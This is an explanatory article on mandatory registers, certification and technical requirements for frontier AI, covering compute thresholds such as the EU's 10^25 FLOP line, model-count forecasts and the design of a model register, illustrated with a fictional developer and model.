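# Mandatory registers, certification and legislated technical requirements for advanced AI

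## What registers, certification and technical requirements are

Governments regulate drugs, aircraft, chemicals and banks by making firms report to an official, get an official's approval, or build their products to a legal specification. In recent years legislators and researchers have tried to apply these methods to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and three legal tools recur in their proposals. A *model register* (or "registry") is a government-held list of AI models or their developers, containing information that developers must file and keep up to date. Under *pre-deployment certification*, a developer may not release a model until a government body, or a third party with government authority, has found that the model meets set criteria. A *legislated technical requirement* is a property or capability that a model, or the system around it, must have by law, such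 as a working shutdown mechanism.

Registers, certification and technical requirements set different conditions for lawful release. Under a register, the developer must submit information and can then release the model. Under certification, the developer must wait for a favourable judgement. A technical requirement makes it illegal to release a model that lacks a specified property, even if nobody has checked the model, but it doesn't require the developer to file anything or wait for approval.

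### Which models, and why regulate them

Nearly all the proposals concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define the term more narrowly, as foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word "could" because much of what they propose applies before anybody knows what a given model can do. The definition excludes specialised models, even a dangerous one that predicts how toxic a compound will be, because more targeted rules may suit those better. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to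 use.

Lawmakers have therefore mostly fallen back on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can only discover a model's capabilities through testing. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that better algorithms can give smaller models similar abilities.

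Governments consider requiring these measures by law mainly because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and because some harms cannot be undone after a model is released.

The gap in knowledge exists partly because most of the expertise is in private companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), so governments often lack the people to design or enforce rules. Governments also have limited access to information. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to volunteer. Even developers do not fully know at first what their models can do. Anderljung and colleagues describe several cases in which a model could do more than its developers expected. In one, users found after release that asking language models to reason step by step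 could improve their performance considerably.

Releasing a trained model can cause harm that nobody can undo. The model is essentially a file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for the weights. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A recall order would not remove such copies, or copies of a model that its developer had published on purpose. Thieves can also take the weights before release, which is why some proposals also cover the training stage.

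A government can act before harm or after it, a choice that predates AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models roughly as US officials approve aircraft, begins with a drug disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company checked a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the stock, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered what was left. The next year Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

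Regulators can also act after a violation by fining the offender, publishing its name or excluding it from the market. Anderljung and colleagues contrast these penalties with licensing, which they call the more preventative approach. Penalties work by deterrence, so they depend on a firm expecting to be caught and to still be in business when the penalty is imposed.

A rule also needs a target, which may be the model, the developer or the use. A register of every model above some level of training compute targets models. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 would have targeted developers. According to Guha and colleagues, it would have required a company to hold a licence to operate if its platform passed set levels of users and sales. The European Union's AI Act initially targeted uses, with a register for AI in eight areas such as law enforcement and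 biometric identification. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center recounts that provisions on general-purpose models were added during the negotiations, which shifted part of the Act's focus from uses to the technology itself. The choice of target is awkward for frontier models because the same model can draft a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with it.

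### One developer under three rules

Suppose a fictional company, Aldermoor, plans to train a frontier model called Heron and sell access to it through a chatbot. What Aldermoor has to do next depends on whether its government has chosen a register, certification or technical requirements.

Under a register of the kind that McKernon and colleagues propose, Aldermoor can train Heron as it likes but must file an entry before releasing it to the public. The entry gives basic facts about the company. It also covers the model's size, the compute used in training, the amount, type and source of the training data, a high-level description of the architecture and hardware, the security measures around the model, and the results of any tests that Aldermoor has run. The company already holds most of this information. Twice a year it must confirm that the entry is still accurate or correct it. The official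 checks that the entry is complete and, if there are enough staff, that it is true. The official does not have to decide whether Heron is safe, and Heron can go on sale on the planned day even if nobody has read the entry.

Aldermoor breaks the law if it does not register Heron. McKernon and colleagues propose fining it a percentage of its annual turnover. They would also require businesses that use frontier models to verify that those models are on the register, so Aldermoor would lose customers as well. Whether a developer has broken this rule depends only on whether it registered the model, not on whether the model is dangerous.

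Under certification, a developer must wait for the regulator's approval before it releases a model. *Certified Safe* sets out a long version of the process, adapted from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Before training starts, Aldermoor applies for an authorisation, giving details of the model, Heron, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. During training, which is monitored, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements for lawful release. The regulator writes the requirements, and for each one Aldermoor plans a set of experiments to show that Heron meets it. After training, Aldermoor performs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the list. If Heron passes, the regulator issues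 a document that sets the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Here, by contrast, if the official makes no finding, Aldermoor cannot lawfully release Heron, however safe it may be. The same is true if Aldermoor never applies. If it releases Heron anyway, the release itself is the offence, and no one needs to prove that the model did any damage.

A *licence* is official permission for an activity that the law otherwise forbids, while certification is a finding about a product. A company can hold a certificate that the law doesn't require, and Anderljung and colleagues discuss such voluntary certification as a form of self-regulation. Once a statute forbids release without the certificate, however, the certificate is in effect a licence to release. Licences can also cover things that pre-deployment certification does not. *Certified Safe* proposes an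 authorisation to train, which is a licence for development, and a government could license Aldermoor as a company, as it licenses a bank, without examining Heron. Guha and colleagues distinguish registration from licensing by how much official deliberation each involves. A regulator reviews a licence application before granting it, while registration is closer to ticking a box, so that the government knows who is doing what and can respond if something goes wrong.

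Suppose instead that the government creates no register or approval process, but passes a law requiring every frontier model to have a working means of shutdown. Aldermoor reads the statute, builds the mechanism, checks that it works and releases Heron without sending anything to anyone. The official gets involved only when there is some reason to look, such as an inspection, an employee's complaint or an accident. If Aldermoor ignores the statute and Heron has no such mechanism, Heron is unlawful from the day of release, even if nobody notices for years. If Heron already had the mechanism, Aldermoor has complied without doing anything. The duty applies before any harm occurs, though enforcement may well come afterwards.

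Research on frontier AI discusses the related idea of safety standards more often than technical requirements. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety standards could in time become enforceable legal requirements, but most of the standards they list govern the developer's conduct, such as assessing risks before release, letting outside experts examine the model, and monitoring for new information afterwards. Aldermoor could do all of that and still release a model with no means of shutdown. A technical requirement in the strict sense concerns what Heron is or can do, regardless of the procedure its makers followed.

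Legislators can combine these tools, and often propose to. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence from it. According to Guha and colleagues, the licence conditions included testing before deployment, incident reporting and audits. A technical requirement can also be one of the criteria that a certifier checks.

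### Where the categories blur

A statute's name for a procedure does not reliably show what the procedure does. The standard example is pesticide registration in the United States, which is in effect a licence. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* section provides that, with some exceptions, no one may sell or distribute an unregistered pesticide. Registration takes more than the kind of filing required of Aldermoor in the first case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighs scientific data, risks and benefits, and may register a product only after the applicant has shown that it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", in the statutory words quoted on the EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* page. An older page, archived in 2008, said that the agency required more than 100 studies and tests, and described what the applicant obtains as a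 "registration, or license" from the EPA. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* section also makes it illegal, subject to exceptions, to sell a pesticide whose registration has been cancelled or suspended.

The most useful test for telling a register from a licence is whether an official can refuse an entry. A scheme is a register if an entry takes effect when the developer files it, and a licence if it takes effect only when an official accepts it. Deadlines for refusal produce cases in between. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, which amendments in 1962 lengthened to 180. If a statute treats an application as approved when the agency misses the deadline, an overstretched agency will in practice run something close to a register, because most applications will go through unexamined.

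Some schemes require only registration for most products but a licence for a few. Guha and colleagues explain that every manufacturer of medical devices in the United States must register with the FDA and list what it sells, and that higher-risk devices can also need approval before they reach the market. Similarly, European chemicals law requires suppliers to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and substances of high concern also need special authorisation. A government could treat AI models the same way, with a short form for most developers and an examination for the few models that concern it.

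The categories overlap in other ways too. If the government publishes a register's entries, the register is also a form of public disclosure. A requirement to report a model's scores on particular tests can amount to a compulsory audit. Guha and colleagues note that if officials must review the audit before the model is released, the arrangement can function as licensing.

A disclosure duty can work as a ban if the developer cannot meet it. Suppose that Aldermoor's government asks only for information, but the form requires a full explanation of why Heron gives each of its answers. Guha and colleagues observed in late 2023 that existing methods struggled to produce explanations for the most advanced systems. If that is still true of Heron, Aldermoor cannot complete the form, and if the law requires a complete form before release, Aldermoor cannot release the model. High cost can have the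 same effect on a small company that cannot pay for the documentation, while a richer competitor can file and proceed. Guha and colleagues expect onerous registration to concentrate AI development in large organisations.

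## Deciding which models and developers the rules cover

A register, a certification scheme and a technical requirement all need a *coverage threshold*, a test for whether a rule applies to a particular model or company. Aldermoor has to know whether the rules cover Heron before it can plan a release. The regulator needs the threshold to identify developers that should have come forward but didn't.

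Legislators have used or proposed four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a financial threshold covers developers above a set level of revenue or spending. A capability threshold covers models that can do certain things, usually as shown by tests. A field-of-use threshold covers models used in certain areas, such as hiring or policing.

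### What the regulator has to know

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs the developer's training records, or enough facts about the model's size and data to estimate the compute used. In recitals to the AI Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, EU lawmakers assumed that a provider will know before finishing a model that it will pass the threshold. A financial threshold requires company accounts, which firms keep anyway. But accounts contain no information about individual models, and the regulator must look at the whole corporate group in case a developer has split its spending among subsidiaries.

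Capability is closest to what governments worry about, but it is the hardest of the four to establish. One proposal that Guha and colleagues list would have covered models that score at least 1300 on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. They argued in 2023 that machine-learning researchers had no agreed way to quantify properties such as catastrophic risk, which would leave a regulator without an objective standard. A model's capabilities can also change after officials have tested it. Someone may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data), connect it to other software or find a better way of prompting it, and any of these could move it above the threshold.

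Developers can also distort the scores. As Guha and colleagues note, a model may do well on a public test only because its training data contained the questions. A developer that wants to avoid registration could instead adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps the ability being tested. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that if finding a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. The public would then know less about such properties, because it currently learns about them mostly from developers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics degrade when people optimise against them, and that better replacement tests will degrade too, so oversight bodies need ways to notice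 when their own measures have stopped working.

To apply a field-of-use threshold, the regulator has to know what customers do with a model and which of their tools count as AI. Guha and colleagues mention that AI is hard to distinguish from the older software that helps doctors make clinical decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a more awkward example from House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions that materially affect access to employment, among other things. When an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the bill might have required an assessment for the posting.

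The EU uses this kind of test for its "high-risk" systems, but has delayed applying it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for AI in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models has not changed.

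### The figures now in law

The best-known compute threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more cumulative compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which make it a model "with systemic risk" and bring extra safety and security duties. The threshold is still in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

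A model that passes the line is only presumed to pose systemic risk. According to Pinsent Masons, its provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and training compute, so even this capability route relies partly on what went into the model.

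The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether something counts as a general-purpose model at all. The figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and the FAQ adds that the rule is not absolute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), Commission experts drew on eight reference models, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

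California and New York set a higher compute threshold for frontier models and add a revenue test. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same two thresholds determine which large developers must file with the state.

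### Working out a model's training compute

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter needs for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these only the *active* parameters count.

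Suppose Aldermoor builds Heron with 100 billion active parameters and trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below New York's. With 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, training compute rises to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's presumption still applies, and Heron now also meets New York's compute test, but Aldermoor counts as a large developer there only if its revenue also exceeds $500 million.

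A third version of Heron shows why the definition of training matters. Its main run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Aldermoor then spends another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A law that counts only the main run does not cover this version. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

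In that example the later stage is about 24 percent of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when governments first adopted compute thresholds, the standard view was that the main run took about 99 percent of the compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to rise.

They also list several cases where it is unclear what compute to count. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and a statute could include or exclude the compute used to generate it. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so someone must decide whether to count the repeated portion twice. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, "training compute" might include all the compute used to run them, and it would then no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones.

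Lawmakers can answer these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, but they can answer them differently. A model could then be covered by the law in one American state but not by a similarly worded law in another. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the accounting method that keeps them below it. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to the subject.

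### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how fast the number will grow. When they wrote it in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and two had used more than 10^26.

They first projected the total compute available for AI work, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used around 90 percent of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives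 their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range containing 90 percent of results in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

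Kumar and Manning tested the method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023. Every real count fell inside their ranges, but they had used data from the same years to build the model, which makes the test weaker evidence. The forecasts also do not translate directly into a regulator's workload. They include, for example, models released only in China, which European and American rules would not cover, but leave out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties by doing so. New York's revenue test would also exclude some developers.

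Still, a regulator with enough staff for 30 models will probably not have enough for 165. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more people and lighten the duties for less risky models, or narrow the rule. A regulator could narrow it by tying the threshold to the largest model so far, for example by resetting it every three months to a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth, though the 90 percent range runs from 6 to 35.

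A relative threshold would suit an agency with a fixed budget, but whether it would suit the public depends on where the danger comes from. If models become dangerous at some absolute level of ability, they remain dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one, yet later models of the same size would escape the rule. A relative threshold makes more sense if the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, since those should appear first in the largest models.

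The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. As more models pass that threshold, it fits the definition less well. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to exceed it within months.

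### Why compute and danger can come apart

Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but exempt some capable models. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that a regulator might have to keep lowering the threshold as better algorithms improve small models. The number of large models is a reason to raise it. A regulator may face both problems at once, and no single threshold would solve both.

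*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways a model can gain ability without a matching rise in its training compute. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the compute and may stay below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A developer can also use more compute when the model runs, which does not add to the training total. For example, the model might work through a problem at length before answering, or the developer might have it produce many answers and keep the best.

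OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this last method prominent. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, many people had expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. Instead, the company used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before it answered, and the model did better on many tasks the longer it reasoned. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model crossed 10^26 FLOP, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

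Even a company's newest flagship model may use less training compute than the one before. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose database Kumar and Manning used, estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have examined the older model first.

These cases weaken the link between compute and capability but do not break it. Distillation needs a large model to learn from, which someone has to train, and extra thinking time helps large models as well as small ones. But the cases do make it less safe to assume that a model below the threshold is harmless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's stronger conclusion that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

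### When a legal measure stops serving its purpose

Legislators often regulate something easy to measure instead of the thing they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls it governance misspecification when this substitute, or proxy, fails. The rule may be *overinclusive*, covering things its purpose gives no reason to cover, or *underinclusive*, missing things it should cover. Most rules are a little of both and can still be worth having. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an order to drive safely.

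Drafters are more likely to cover too much or too little when a technology is new, because they have to guess how it will develop. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and it passed a home recording law that excluded computer hard drives from the definition of a digital music recording. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device because it copied files from a hard drive. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Its first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new models with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

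The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the American export control on supercomputers. The government defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second, and in 1991 set the threshold at 195 million. Ordinary computers kept improving, and restrictions on machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere hurt American firms. Officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and by the end of 2000 it had reached 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link large numbers of uncontrolled computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006.

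The parallel with AI is imperfect, because linking many small machines defeated a limit on each machine's speed but would not defeat a limit on training compute, which counts every operation wherever it takes place. Falling prices and better algorithms are a problem for both kinds of limit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. As compute gets cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold become more capable. Even a well-chosen compute threshold is therefore likely to become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon.

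The suggested remedies are to state the rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret it accordingly, to review regularly whether the proxy still works, and to let an agency change it quickly. The text of the AI Act provides for most of this. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that thresholds should change over time and be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but it was the same in the July 2026 text as in the original Act.

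### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer rather than on individual models. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute. The proposal doesn't specify what covered developers must do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

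One reason to base coverage on a developer's spending rather than a model's properties is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training can also follow a budget more easily than a training method, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. Another reason is that some risks do not come from any single model, so rules about the properties of individual models would miss them. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful systems, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as a team, each below the compute threshold.

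They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A pill, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company also removes the need to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models, and under a model-based rule someone must decide which changes require a new filing. A covered company could instead report on all its models at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

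A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier. A second objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a small developer could release one while spending far less than $1 billion. They concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate risky systems behind the frontier, and argue only that the largest developers would still need special rules.

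A spending test suits a government that mainly wants to watch the companies most likely to produce something new, but it is a poor way to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, particularly if distillation continues to make such abilities cheaper.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way of choosing which models to examine. Kumar and Manning, citing Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe training compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of a model. Despite its warnings, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a proxy of this kind "almost certainly necessary" to the reporting rules for frontier models in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that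 nobody has found a better model-based proxy, though they take this as a reason to look beyond models.

How well the defence works depends on what happens to a model caught by the filter. Under a simple register, covering an unremarkable model means some paperwork for its developer. Certification could delay the model by months, so a crude test does more harm there unless officials can quickly exempt models that pose little danger. The EU offers such a second step by letting providers contest its presumption. It is harder to correct the opposite error, where the filter misses a model that should be covered. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but somebody has to notice it first, and its developer may have had no duty to report the training run.

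Legislators can also combine the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, and would cover all of the company's activities. They consider it a sensible intermediate step, though it brings back the problems of counting compute. California and New York have partly adopted this approach by pairing the 10^26 line with a revenue test. Small firms are exempt from the heavier rules even if they train a very large model. A rich company whose models all stay below the compute line is also exempt from those rules, since a developer has to meet both conditions.

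## How a model register works

Once a law defines which models it covers, the government still has to get accurate information from developers to officials who can use it. A register does this in stages, and something can go wrong at each one. The duty to file arises, the developer files, an official checks the entry, others consult it, the developer keeps it up to date, and the government punishes anyone whose entry is false or missing.

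Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed an early version of a model register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that governments should start by gathering basic information about who was training the largest models. Anyone developing a model at least slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 would have to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and the data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, but registration would bring no other duties for the time being. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the United States start without new legislation.

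The following year Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly worked with McKernon and colleagues on a much fuller design, which keeps the register separate from licensing and mandatory standards. In 2024 the methods for testing models, securing them and reporting incidents were immature, so a government that built standards into the register would have been enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well. A government could add licensing later through a separate law and use the register to find the models that law covers.

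### When the duty arises

Under the 2024 design, a developer must register a model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or on at least 10^14 tokens, or that has at least 10^12 active parameters. The compute threshold drops to 10^23 FLOP for models that were trained mainly on data about dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that have been shown to make work in those fields easier. The thresholds exclude every model released before January 2024.

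Developers must file before releasing a model to the public, which is later than in some other industries. American drug companies, for instance, must register a new drug before clinical trials begin. McKernon and colleagues decided against an early deadline because a developer that has just started training cannot yet report the final compute or any test results. Developers also build many versions that they never release, and registering all of them would create work for developers and regulators.

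The disadvantage is that the official may first hear of a model when it is about to go on sale. McKernon and colleagues accept that harm can occur before then, for example if the developer loses control of the model during testing. In the longer term, they want governments to have some view of development.

A developer can also avoid the duty by not registering, or by designing a product that falls outside it. Guha and colleagues give the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which responded to American export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit. Failure to register is harder to deal with, because a register lists only the developers who filed, not those who should have. Hadfield and colleagues argue that most honest companies will register, so a company that avoids such a light duty gives the police a reason to look at it more closely. But the police must first learn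 that the model exists in some other way, such as from an advertisement, an employee's tip or a customer's question.

### What the developer files

Developers rarely release just one model. GPT-3 began as eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be grouped under the name. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer register similar models together. The entry would give full details only for the versions that rank highest on size, compute, amount of training data or specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous best by 20 percent on one of these measures. Otherwise the developer would only add the version's name to the entry. Models released more than two years after the first registration would have to go into a new family, because better algorithms could make them far more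 capable at the same size.

Suppose Aldermoor registers the version of Heron that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A successor that takes 1.3 × 10^26 needs only a name, and one that takes 1.5 × 10^26 needs a full filing. If each version becomes the baseline for the next, four successive versions, each using 19 percent more compute than the last, would double the training compute without a full filing. A statute could close this loophole by comparing every version with the last one filed in full.

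Aldermoor might also try to put all its models into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, every member of a family must have the same security measures and the same degree of openness, and a stricter rule triggered by one member would apply to all. The second deterrent is weak until another law imposes stricter rules.

The simplest fields identify the developer and the model. They include the company's legal name, an emergency contact, and whether the model is on the market or withdrawn. If Heron starts giving customers instructions for making a nerve agent, an official with this entry knows whom to call. Another field records whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code, which the official needs to know to determine whether the model can still be withdrawn.

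The three numerical fields are the number of parameters (total and active), the training compute (including later training) and the number of training tokens. An official can use them to compare models and to see how fast the frontier is moving. The official can also check them against one another, because parameters and tokens together give an estimate of the compute. The version of Heron with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens should have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Aldermoor files that compute figure but only 20 trillion tokens, half of the compute is unexplained. McKernon and colleagues allow errors of 10 percent in the parameter count and the compute and 5 percent in the tokens, which together could account for a gap of just under 30 percent. The official can then ask whether Aldermoor used the remaining compute for reinforcement learning or miscounted.

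The developer also selects the types of training data from a list, such as text, video, genetic data or chemical toxicity data. An official looking for models that might help with biological weapons could start with those trained on genetic data. The entry would not help in a copyright dispute, because McKernon and colleagues left out the source and copyright status of the data. They expected developers to object so strongly to disclosing these details that the whole register would be delayed.

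The *architecture* field describes the model's internal design: its general type, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, and the forms of input it accepts. It helps officials interpret the numbers in other fields, since a small model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one. But developers have reasons to keep the description vague, and officials may not be able to tell when they have.

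For hardware, the developer reports the total computing capacity of the clusters that train and run the model, and names any cloud provider it uses. The capacity gives officials a second check on the compute figure. A cluster capable of 10^19 operations a second would need about 139 days at full speed to perform 1.2 × 10^26, so an official would question the figures if Aldermoor had announced that training took six weeks. The cloud provider might also be able to confirm the developer's account independently. The developer does not report the locations of data centres because that information would help saboteurs and spies.

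In the security field, the developer describes how it protects the weights, the source code and its own training data. An official could compare the description with a published scale, such as the security levels that the research organisation RAND drew up for model weights, and warn a company that seems vulnerable. But the official cannot order the company to improve its security unless the register has mandatory standards.

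Developers must report the methods and results of any tests they have run, including *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. McKernon and colleagues do not require any particular test, because they consider existing tests inadequate to show that a model is safe. An official might learn from the results that a model had given real help with a dangerous task. However, officials will often find it difficult to compare developers that ran different tests, and a developer that ran few tests will have little to report. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests, as is done for clinical trials, and report the data, measures and procedures used. If developers had to register tests before running them, it would be harder to leave out tests with embarrassing results.

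In the last main field, the developer states which warning signs it will monitor after release, what level triggers a response, and when it will inform the government. After an accident, an official could compare what the developer did with what it had said it would do. Incident reports would go to a separate database.

### Checking, consulting and updating the entry

An official can check some of these fields remotely. Anyone can test whether Heron's weights are available to download, and simple arithmetic exposes careless errors in the numbers. But a developer that consistently understates its parameters, tokens and compute would pass this arithmetic check. Guha and colleagues warn that some claims can be verified only through in-depth audits, which regulators may lack the staff or legal authority to conduct. The security and testing fields, which bear most directly on danger, probably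 require such audits.

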